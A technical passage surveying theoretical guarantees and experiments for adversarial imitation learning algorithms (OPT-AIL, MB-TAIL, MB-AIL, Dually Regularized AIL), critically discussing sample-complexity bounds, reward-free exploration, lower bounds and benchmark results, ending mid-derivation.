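Bounding the estimation error from the learner's own trajectories does not require a covering number. The algorithm picks $r_k$ before it runs $\pi_k$, so the next trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of $V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}$. The errors from different rounds are not independent, because earlier trajectories influence later rewards, but each has mean zero given everything that came before. They therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their average by $H\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$.

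Fitting $Q_k$ reuses the trajectories in every round, so the proof again needs a cover, this time of both $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{R}$. It also needs Freedman's inequality, which is more precise because it accounts for the variance. For a fixed $Q$ and $r$, the proof compares the squared residual of $Q_h$ with that of its Bellman update. The expected difference is the squared Bellman error, and the variance is at most $16H^2$ times that expectation, so the difference has little noise when the Bellman error is small. This comparison requires completeness, which ensures that the class contains the Bellman update.

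As a result, $C$ grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a cruder inequality, $C$ would grow like $\sqrt K$, policy error would shrink only as $K^{-1/4}$, and reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ would take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### The two complexity bounds

Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitation gap is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_Q/\lambda$, provided that, up to constants,

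$$N\ge\frac{H^2\log\big(\max_h\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{R}_h)/\delta\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

$$K\ge\frac{H^4d_{\rm GEC}\log\big(Hd_{\rm GEC}\max_h\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{Q}_h)\mathcal{N}_\rho(\mathcal{R}_h)/(\delta\varepsilon)\big)+H^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the average regret of the reward picker, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the error in solving step 3. Since $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt K$, a constant error in step 3 matters less in longer runs. The number of demonstrations depends only on the reward class, while the number of episodes also depends on the environment and on $\mathcal{Q}$.

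In linear MDPs with $d$ features, OPT-AIL and BRIG both need about $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. OPT-AIL needs about $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and BRIG about $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$, so OPT-AIL has the better episode bound when there are more features than steps. These bounds don't account for computation. BRIG only has to solve linear regressions, while OPT-AIL's theorem assumes a solver that can nearly minimise a difficult objective in every round.

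One factor of $H$ appears avoidable. At each step $h$, the proof covers the Q-functions and rewards of all $H$ steps together, although the residual at that step involves only $Q_h$, $Q_{h+1}$ and $r_h$. Covering only these would reduce $H^4$ to $H^3$, the power that the regret bound for MEX implies when written in the same form.

Xu and colleagues also compare their result with a worst-case bound for behavioural cloning, which requires about $H^3\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a class of $|\Pi|$ policies at each step. OPT-AIL needs fewer by a factor of $H$ if its reward class is similar in size to the policy class, but rewards may be easier or harder to describe than policies. Xu and colleagues do not determine whether general function classes permit bounds that do not grow with the horizon. Li and colleagues later showed that they do, using an algorithm that learns a model of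 the environment.

### Choosing the reward with a no-regret method

For a convex reward class, projected gradient descent makes $\varepsilon_r$ shrink like $1/\sqrt K$. For non-convex classes, Xu and colleagues suggest follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the past losses before minimising their sum. This method's usual guarantee assumes that the opponent cannot see the current random choice. In OPT-AIL the learner sees $r_k$ before it picks $\pi_k$, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

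A small example shows that no other method can fill the gap. Suppose there are two actions, the class contains only the rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the expert picks each action half the time. Whichever reward the algorithm infers, the learner's best response earns 1 and the expert earns 0.5, so the reward picker's loss is 0.5 in every round. The losses of the two rewards add up to zero in each round, so at least one of them has an average loss of zero or less in hindsight. The average regret is therefore at least 0.5 for any way of choosing the rewards.

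The learner may still imitate well here. If the inferred rewards alternate, it plays each action half the time, as the expert does. But this doesn't follow from the theorem, because $\varepsilon_r$ never shrinks. Adding all weighted averages of the two rewards to the class makes it convex and restores the guarantee.

### Learning the reward from old data

The practical version of OPT-AIL uses a neural network as the reward. In round $k$, it trains this network to minimise the sum of all earlier losses plus a regulariser, a standard no-regret method called follow-the-regularised-leader. The sum of losses equals $k$ times the difference between the average total reward of all stored trajectories and that of the demonstrations. The network therefore learns to distinguish the expert from all the learner's past policies, not just the latest one.

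Practitioners had already found that this off-policy reward learning works well, and Xu and colleagues offer an explanation. The reward picker needs a low total loss over all rounds, and each stored trajectory comes from the policy whose loss it helps to estimate, so old data suit this objective. The earlier two-action example also supports using old data, since a reward player that reacted only to the latest policy kept cycling.

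*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) studies a different update, in which the reward takes one gradient step per round. The gradient compares the expert with the average of the $N_{\rm old}$ most recent policies. Gradient descent should use the gradient of the latest loss, so data from older policies bias the step, but they also reduce noise because there are more trajectories to average.

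The policy must change slowly to keep the bias small. Chen and colleagues use OAL's mirror-descent update and prove that in every state the action probabilities change by at most about $A/\sqrt K$ from one round to the next. With $B$ new trajectories per round and unlimited demonstrations, apprenticeship regret is then of order

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}}_{\text{policy updates}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{H^2SAK}}_{\text{reward updates}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{H^4A^2(N_{\rm old}-1)^2K}}_{\text{bias from old data}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{H^3SAK/(BN_{\rm old})}}_{\text{estimation noise}},$$

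without logarithms. Average regret tends to zero as long as $N_{\rm old}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. The last two terms balance when $N_{\rm old}$ is about $(S/(HAB))^{1/3}$, so larger state spaces favour more old data.

The bound is stronger evidence that reusing old data is safe than that it helps. Old data reduce only the estimation noise, which is always smaller than the policy-update term. The bias they introduce also stays below that term as long as $N_{\rm old}-1$ is at most $S/\sqrt A$, so the algorithm can reuse a fair amount of data without making the overall bound much worse.

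In experiments, old data helped far more than the formula for the best $N_{\rm old}$ predicts. Chen and colleagues tested navigation in empty square rooms with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. With data from 32 policies, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions in each room. With data from the latest policy alone, it needed all 10,000 interactions in the smallest room and did not match the expert in the other two. For the largest room, which has 81 states, 5 actions and 27 steps, the formula gives a best $N_{\rm old}$ of about 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. On three simulated robots, every setting that reused data beat the one that did not, but the best amount of reuse followed no clear pattern.

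Chen and colleagues add that using data from all past policies also works in practice, although their proof doesn't cover it. In each round, OPT-AIL's code takes a single gradient step on the sum of all losses, whereas follow-the-regularised-leader requires minimising that sum. Apart from the regulariser and the step size, this is Chen and colleagues' update with every past policy included. Xu and colleagues' explanation covers the objective, but not the use of a single gradient step to optimise it.

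### Experiments from 2024

Xu and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark, including walking, hopping and spinning an object with a finger. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Xu and colleagues gave each learner 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations and 500,000 interactions with the environment, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They compared OPT-AIL with behavioural cloning and four other deep imitation methods: IQLearn, PPIL, FILTER and HyPE.

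OPT-AIL matched or beat the other methods on all eight tasks, and its advantage was clearest with few demonstrations. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to reach or nearly reach the expert's level on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. It also learned at least as fast as the others on every task.

These results show that the practical algorithm was competitive in 2024, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it. The code replaces the Bellman error estimate with an ordinary temporal-difference loss, which doesn't subtract the noise term, and approximates the greedy policy with an actor network. Its optimism term favours Q-functions that give the learner's actions higher values than random ones, in states from both the stored trajectories and the demonstrations. The weight of this term is only 0.001, and Xu and colleagues report no runs without it, so it is unknown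 how much optimism contributes.

The comparison also slightly favours OPT-AIL. Xu and colleagues set the strength of its reward network's regulariser to 1 on three tasks and 10 on the others, while the baselines always used 10. They say they tried other values for the baselines and found that the default worked well.

The tests measure return under the true reward, so they can't separate policy error from reward error. They also don't test how the number of episodes depends on the horizon or the size of the reward class. At the benchmark's usual 1,000 steps per episode, 500,000 interactions are only 500 episodes, while $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ alone is $10^8$ for an accuracy of one tenth of the maximum return. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about runs this short, and the good performance must depend on features of these tasks that the worst-case bound doesn't take into account.

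## MB-TAIL and MB-AIL: learning the environment once for every reward

OPT-AIL has to refit its Q-function in every round, using a function class rich enough for every reward it might infer, because a Q-value depends on the reward as well as the transition probabilities. A learner can avoid both requirements by estimating the transition probabilities, which don't depend on the reward, and planning with them.

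Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B otherwise. If only A gives a reward of 1, the action's Q-value is 0.7. If the reward moves to B, the Q-value becomes 0.3, but the learner can't work this out from the old Q-value, because an action that leads to A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a third state C would also go from 0.7, but to 0. A learned model that assigns probability 0.68 to A and 0.32 to B gives Q-values of 0.68 under the first reward and 0.32 under the second, so the error is 0.02 both times.

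Write $V^{\pi}_{P,r}$ for the value of a policy when the transitions are $P$. For an estimated model $\hat P$, any policy and any reward,

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat P,r}-V^{\pi}_{P,r}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_h}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V^{\pi}_{h+1;\hat P,r}(s')\Big].$$

The immediate rewards cancel because both values use the same $r$. The reward remains only in the value of the next state, which is always between 0 and $H$, so one bound on the model's error works for every reward. The formula also shows that the model has to be accurate in the states that $\pi$ visits. A new reward may require a policy that visits states the learner has never seen, so the learner still has to explore.

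### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays $K$ episodes and sees states and actions but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to find a near-optimal policy from the stored data alone.

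For each state and step, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that reach it. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from those it found. Some states are so hard to reach at a given step that no policy does so with probability above $\delta=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. The algorithm can ignore these cases because there are at most $SH$ of them, and together they change a policy's value by at most $SH\cdot\delta\cdot H=\varepsilon/2$.

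After about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the data are good enough for any number of rewards, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Adversarial imitation needs this because each inferred reward depends on how the learner has behaved. Jin and colleagues also prove that any such method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With one reward known in advance, $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ are enough, so preparing for every reward requires an extra factor of $S$.

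Learning a model has a bigger advantage outside the tabular setting. According to *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), reward-free exploration can take a number of episodes exponential in $H$ if we know only that the optimal Q-function is linear. If the transition model is linear in $d$ features, the paper's algorithm needs about $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

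### MB-TAIL: explore first, then imitate inside the model

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to imitation in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning), first learns a model of the environment without any reward, then estimates the expert's occupancy, and finally runs the game between policy and reward inside the model.

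For the first stage it uses RF-Express, a method by Ménard and colleagues that treats uncertainty as a reward. Each state-action pair gets a score roughly inversely proportional to the number of times it has been visited. The algorithm plans the path with the highest total score, follows it, updates the scores, and stops when even the most uncertain path has a low total. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) similarly replaces the missing reward with an exploration-driven one in linear MDPs.

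With high probability, the resulting model satisfies $|V^{\pi}_{\hat P,r}-V^{\pi}_{P,r}|\le\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}$ for all policies and all bounded rewards. In each round of the game, the planner finds a policy within $\varepsilon_{\rm RL}$ of the best one for $r_k$ in the model. Hence

$$V^{E}_{P,r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{P,r_k}\le V^{E}_{\hat P,r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{\hat P,r_k}+2\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}\le\varepsilon_{\rm RL}+2\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}.$$

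The analysis repeats the MWAL argument with an extra term, $\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}$, for the model's error. It bounds policy error in every round without analysing regret, but more rounds don't tighten that bound because the exploration phase has already fixed $\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}$. The game takes about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which require only computation. The algorithm can calculate each policy's occupancy in the model, so it averages the occupancies and returns the single policy that the average defines, rather than drawing one of the policies at random. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most $2\varepsilon_{\rm EST}+2\varepsilon_{\rm RFE}+\varepsilon_{\rm OPT}$, where $\varepsilon_{\rm EST}$ is the error in the expert's estimated occupancy and $\varepsilon_{\rm OPT}$ is the error in solving the game.

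MB-TAIL also needs fewer demonstrations than OAL because it estimates the expert's occupancy differently. It assumes a deterministic expert and splits the $N$ demonstrations in half. The first half shows the expert's action in every state it contains, and the learner runs a policy in the real environment that copies these actions. As long as the policy's episodes stay within these known states, they have the same distribution as the expert's, so the learner can estimate this part of the occupancy from its own experience. It uses the second half only for paths that leave the known states.

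The expert takes such a path with probability at most about $HS/N$. Estimating such a small part of a distribution from $N$ samples gives an error of about $\sqrt{S\cdot(HS/N)/N}=\sqrt H\,S/N$ at each step, or $H^{3/2}S/N$ in total. Counting state-action pairs in the demonstrations, as OAL does, gives a total error of about $H\sqrt{S/N}$.

| Method, deterministic expert | Demonstrations | Interactions |
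|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $H^2S/\varepsilon$ | none |
| OAL | $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MB-TAIL | $H^{3/2}S/\varepsilon$ | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions (Supplementary Material)* explains that OAL needs fewer demonstrations here than in its own theorem because the expert is deterministic. OAL's bonuses already contribute a factor of $S^2$ to its bound, so preparing for every possible reward doesn't make MB-TAIL's bound worse than OAL's in $S$.

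The first and last rows show a proven benefit of interaction. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) cites a lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues showing that every offline method has an imitation gap of at least order $SH^2/N$ in the worst case. MB-TAIL needs fewer demonstrations by a factor of $\sqrt H$, which is a factor of ten at 100 steps.

Xu, Li and colleagues tested MB-TAIL on Reset Cliff, a small task known to be hard for imitation, with 100 demonstrations and 20 random seeds. MB-TAIL had a smaller imitation gap than OAL for the same number of interactions. Beyond 500 interactions, it also beat the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, which didn't interact with the environment. An extension replaces $S$ in all the bounds with a smaller number of abstract states, if merged states have the same rewards, transitions and expert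 actions.

### MB-AIL: learning the model during imitation

Reward-free exploration has to cover every reachable part of the environment, including parts the learner would not visit under any inferred reward. MB-AIL (model-based adversarial imitation learning), the algorithm of Li and colleagues, explores only as far as is worthwhile under the current reward. It also works with general model classes and with experts with stochastic policies.

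Its analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step and that the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1. The learner has a class $\mathcal P$ of candidate models that contains the true one, $P^\star$. Round $k$ has four steps:

1. Play $\pi_{k-1}$ for one episode and add the trajectory to the data.
2. Choose $r_k$ with a no-regret method, using the same kind of losses as OPT-AIL.
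3. Keep every model that explains the observed transitions almost as well as the best one:

$$\hat{\mathcal P}_k=\Big\{P\in\mathcal P:\ell_k(P)\ge\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}\ell_k(P')-\beta\Big\},\qquad \ell_k(P)=\sum_{i<k}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log P(s_{i,h+1}\mid s_{i,h},a_{i,h}).$$

4. Choose a policy $\pi_k$ and a model $P_k$ from this set together, so that the value $V^{\pi}_{P,r_k}$ is as large as possible.

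The set in step 3 is the version space, and $\ell_k(P)$ is the logarithm of the probability that model $P$ gives to the transitions observed so far. Suppose the learner has tried an action 100 times and succeeded 50 times. With $\beta=2$, the version space contains success probabilities from about 0.40 to 0.60. The planner is optimistic, so it assumes 0.60 if $r_k$ rewards success and 0.40 if the next reward favours failure. Changing the reward doesn't change the version space. After 10,000 tries with the same success rate, the range is only 0.49 to 0.51, so the planner's assumption is close to the observed rate under either reward.

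### Reusing a fixed-reward proof

Li and colleagues split apprenticeship regret into reward error and policy error. For policy error, they follow a 2024 proof by Wang, Zhou, Lui and Sun for model-based reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, replacing the true reward with $r_k$.

The proof starts from optimism. The true model is in the version space with high probability, so the planner could have chosen it together with the expert's policy. Its actual choice has at least as high a predicted value, and therefore

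$$V^{E}_{P^\star,r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{P^\star,r_k}\le V^{\pi_k}_{P_k,r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{P^\star,r_k}.$$

This bounds policy error by how much the chosen model overestimates the value of the learner's policy. The step requires a policy class that contains the expert, or at least some policy as good as the expert under each inferred reward. Li and colleagues assume only that the class contains the optimal policy. That is enough when the reward is fixed, but when it changes, it is enough only if the expert is that optimal policy.

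By the formula at the start of this section, the overstatement is a sum of prediction errors along the learner's path. Their size depends on the squared Hellinger distance between the two models, $\sum_{s'}(\sqrt{P_k(s'\mid s,a)}-\sqrt{P^\star(s'\mid s,a)})^2$, and on how much the value varies across possible next states. Maximum likelihood keeps the distance small on past data, and the eluder dimension $d_E$ limits how often a model that fits all past data can be wrong on the next path.

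| Step of the proof | Role of the reward |
|---|---|
| $P^\star$ stays in the version space | none |
| The distances between $P_k$ and $P^\star$ on past data add up to at most $22\log(K\lvert\mathcal P\rvert/\delta)$ | none |
| The eluder dimension extends this fit to the current path, except in a few rounds | none |
| Optimism | the planner knows $r_k$ before it chooses |
| Errors in the model become errors in value | next-state values are between 0 and 1 for every reward in $\mathcal R$ |
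| The variances along an episode add up to at most the variance of its total reward | the bound uses the largest variance over $\mathcal R$ |

The first three steps never mention a reward, so they hold unchanged. The others only need properties that every reward in the class has. The result is

$$\text{policy error}\lesssim\frac1K\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2\,d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}}+\frac{d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}}{K},$$

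where $\sigma_k^2$ is the largest variance of the total reward under $\pi_k$ for any reward in $\mathcal R$, and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}$ measures the size of the model class. The size of the reward class doesn't appear. In OPT-AIL's bound it does, because a Q-function has to fit targets that contain the reward.

For reward error, the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which gives smaller errors when the total reward varies little:

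$$\text{reward error}\lesssim\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{N}}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{N}+\frac1K\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{K}.$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the expert's largest variance over $\mathcal R$, and $1/\sqrt K$ is the reward player's regret. (Some lines of the appendix have the $1/K$ of the fourth term inside the square root, which would stop the term from shrinking. The main theorem has it in the right place.)

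Li and colleagues also state this lemma for finite reward classes, where it can fail. In the earlier example with two rewards and an expert who picks each action half the time, reward error is at least 0.5 however long the algorithm runs. Allowing weighted averages of the rewards again fixes this. Estimation errors and variances are still always largest at one of the original rewards, so the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of original rewards.

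### The variance-dependent bound

Adding the two lemmas gives the number of episodes and demonstrations that MB-AIL needs for an average apprenticeship regret of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma^2$ for the largest variance over all policies and rewards, and without logarithmic factors in $K$, $H$ and $N$,

$$K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2\big(d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}\big)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon},\qquad N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\varepsilon}.$$

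A total reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of demonstrations is therefore at most 2,500. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the factor is 100, the same as $1/\varepsilon$.

If policies and transitions are deterministic, the variances are zero and $N$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. But $K$ still contains $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the reward player makes only one update per episode and its regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. MB-TAIL avoids this because it updates the reward inside the model, without using episodes. Regularisation, covered in the next section, can also speed up this part.

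Both numbers depend on the horizon only through logarithms. On the same scale of total reward, OPT-AIL's interaction bound contains a factor of $H^2$. Part of the improvement comes from assuming that the transitions are the same at every step. If each step had its own transitions, $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}$ would grow in proportion to $H$.

The bound also holds when the reward class contains a single reward, which must be the true one. Then $r_k$ never changes, the reward error is exactly zero, and the learner needs no demonstrations, because MB-AIL uses them only to tell the rewards in the class apart. The algorithm reduces to optimistic model-based reinforcement learning. Optimism holds against every policy in the policy class, so the bound on policy error becomes a bound on regret, and the learner may end up better than the expert.

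### How far the lower bounds go

To find out how much data any algorithm needs, Li and colleagues construct problems with one secret in the dynamics and another in the reward. Each episode starts with a random string $s$ of $d_R$ plus and minus signs. The learner picks a string $a_P$ of $d_P$ signs and one extra sign $a_R$. With probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon_P\langle\mu,a_P\rangle$ it enters a state that pays rewards for the rest of the episode, and otherwise it gets stuck in a state that pays nothing. In the good state, each step pays

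$$\frac{\tau}{H}\Big(\frac12+\frac{a_R}{2d_R}\langle\theta,s\rangle\Big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale and hence the variance. The string $\mu$ is the secret of the dynamics, and $\theta$ that of the reward. The expert's actions lean slightly towards the right answers to both. Since the learner never sees rewards, it can discover $\theta$ only from demonstrations, but it can discover $\mu$ from demonstrations or by acting.

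In this family, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is proportional to $d_R$ and $\log|\mathcal P|$ to $d_P$. The theorem says that any algorithm needs, up to constants,

$$N\ge\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K\ge\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first bound matches MB-AIL's except for the factor $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$. Whether that factor is necessary is an open question even for tabular problems. The printed proof subtracts more than $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from one half, so it ends with a negative constant. However, a standard argument that compares the possible values of $\theta$ in pairs gives the same rate.

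The claim that MB-AIL's use of interaction is optimal when demonstrations are scarce rests on the second bound. Li and colleagues note that this bound becomes trivial once $N$ exceeds about $\log(\sigma\log|\mathcal P|/\varepsilon)$. But the first bound requires $N$ to be much larger than this, unless $\sigma$ is at most a few times $\varepsilon$. For $\sigma_E=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, it requires about 400 demonstrations, and the factor $e^{-400}$ then makes the second bound negligible. The optimality claim is therefore limited to problems where a few demonstrations are enough to identify the reward.

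### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning searches a class $\Pi$ of policies, while MB-AIL uses the demonstrations to search a class of rewards. Li and colleagues compare their result with the bounds for cloning that Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The table gives the leading terms for the number of demonstrations:

| Expert | Transitions | Behavioural cloning | MB-AIL |
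|---|---|---|---|
| stochastic | stochastic | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| stochastic | deterministic | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| deterministic | stochastic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| deterministic | deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\varepsilon$ |

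With a stochastic expert, both methods have the same rate, and MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations if rewards are simpler to describe than policies. Cloning does better in the third row. If a deterministic expert always takes an action whose reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, one demonstration is enough to copy the action. But estimating the expert's average reward to within 0.01 takes about 2,500, because each one shows only a random outcome.

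Li and colleagues interpret this row as a fundamental gap between the two approaches, and treat the $1/\varepsilon$ rate known for tabular problems as a special case. MB-TAIL is evidence that the gap comes from how MB-AIL estimates the expert's value. Like MB-AIL, it plays an adversarial game, but it copies the actions of a deterministic expert and learns the random outcomes from its own episodes, so it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations even with stochastic transitions. Nobody has yet shown that this works for general function classes.

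### Experiments on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of MB-AIL on three MuJoCo robots, with 64 expert trajectories per task and three random seeds. The table shows the total reward per episode:

| Task | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3609 | 2857 | 3212 | 3439 | 3451 |
| Walker2d | 4637 | 2697 | 3777 | 4238 | 4170 |
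| Humanoid | 5885 | 343 | 1614 | 2014 | 5816 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, MB-AIL and OPT-AIL earned almost the same reward. On Humanoid, MB-AIL reached 99% of the expert's reward and OPT-AIL reached 34%. MB-AIL also learned faster, taking about 60,000 steps on Hopper compared with OPT-AIL's 210,000, about 120,000 on Walker2d compared with 320,000, and about 90,000 on Humanoid compared with 220,000. The Humanoid step counts aren't directly comparable, because OPT-AIL never came close to MB-AIL's score.

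The experiment used only three seeds, but the difference on Humanoid is far larger than the reported spread of 342 for OPT-AIL and 15 for MB-AIL. This version of Humanoid describes the robot's state with 45 numbers instead of the standard several hundred, which makes it easier to model. The experiment also used 64 demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about how the methods perform when demonstrations are scarce, which is when interaction should matter most.

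The code replaces the version space in the theorem's algorithm with seven neural networks, simulates one trajectory with each, and trains the policy on the trajectory with the highest inferred reward. In a random environment, this choice favours lucky outcomes as well as uncertain models. The networks also train on the expert's transitions, which the version space doesn't use. None of the reported tests removes the optimism, so the advantage on Humanoid could come from using a model rather than from optimism.

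Another test varied network sizes to check whether rewards are simpler than policies. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while shrinking the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered it to 705. The full-size score suggests that the task was Walker2d, where behavioural cloning reached 2,697 with a policy network of two 256-unit layers. If so, a network of that size can represent a much better policy than MB-AIL found, and at least part of the drop must come from training rather than the size of the policy class.

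In a separate test on a 9-by-9 grid with a single demonstration, the online learner did about as well as behavioural cloning when each cell had its own reward, and clearly better when blocks of cells shared one. Li and colleagues cite this as support for their bound's dependence on the reward class. But the learner used Q-learning with a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstration. It had no model of the environment and no reward player, so neither lemma applies to it.

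## Dually Regularized AIL: faster rates for a different objective

Every algorithm so far that has to explore needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Penalising extreme choices can speed up both the learner and the reward player. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li, Braverman and Zhang (2026) penalise the learner for deviating from a reference policy and the reward player for using large rewards. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations and $1/\varepsilon$ episodes to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, even if the expert acts randomly. The faster rate doesn't carry over to the imitation gap, which is a different measure of error.

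### Two penalties and a saddle point

The policy penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero if two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The learner knows a reference policy $\pi^{\rm ref}$, which could come from behavioural cloning or simply choose actions uniformly. The KL cost of a policy and its regularised value are

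$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi^{\rm ref}_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],\qquad J_r(\pi)=V^{\pi}_r-\tau\,C(\pi),$$

where $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a uniform reference, the penalty favours randomness, like the entropy bonus in GAIL.

Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a second penalty of strength $\alpha$ applies to their squares:

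$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,r)=J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E_h}[r_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}_h}[r_h^2]\Big].$$

The reward player tries to increase $\mathcal L$ and the learner tries to reduce it. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, splits the penalty between places the expert visits and places the learner visits. *LS-IQ* (2023) applies such a penalty to the mixture of the two occupancies. With this penalty, the learner minimises a bounded $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures distance using squared differences in probability.

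After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns a policy $\bar\pi$ drawn at random from $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, along with the average reward $\bar r$. The theorem bounds their saddle-point gap, written Gap below. This gap is the maximum of $\mathcal L(\bar\pi,r)$ over rewards $r$ in the class, minus the minimum of $\mathcal L(\pi,\bar r)$ over policies $\pi$. It is zero exactly when neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

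A zero gap doesn't mean that the learner matches the expert. Take the expert who plays $a$ with probability 3/4 and $b$ otherwise, with a uniform reference, $\omega=1/2$ and $\alpha=\tau=1$. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $p$, the worst reward leaves it with a total penalty of

$$\frac{(3/4-p)^2}{2\alpha\,m(1-m)}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,1/2),\qquad m=\frac{3/4+p}{2},$$

apart from a constant. The minimum is at $p\approx0.63$. At the saddle point the learner therefore plays $a$ 63% of the time, and its imitation gap under the true reward $(1,0)$ is 0.12. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.1 moves $p$ to 0.731 and the imitation gap to 0.019.

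### Splitting the gap

For a fixed reward, the part of the reward penalty that depends on the learner's occupancy acts as extra income for the learner. Minimising $\mathcal L(\pi,r)$ over policies is the same as maximising $J_{u}(\pi)$ for the shaped reward $u=r+\frac{\alpha(1-\omega)}{2}r^2$. Write $u_k$ for the shaped version of $r_k$ and $J^*_{u}$ for the largest regularised value under $u$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k\mathcal L(\pi_k,r_k)$ gives

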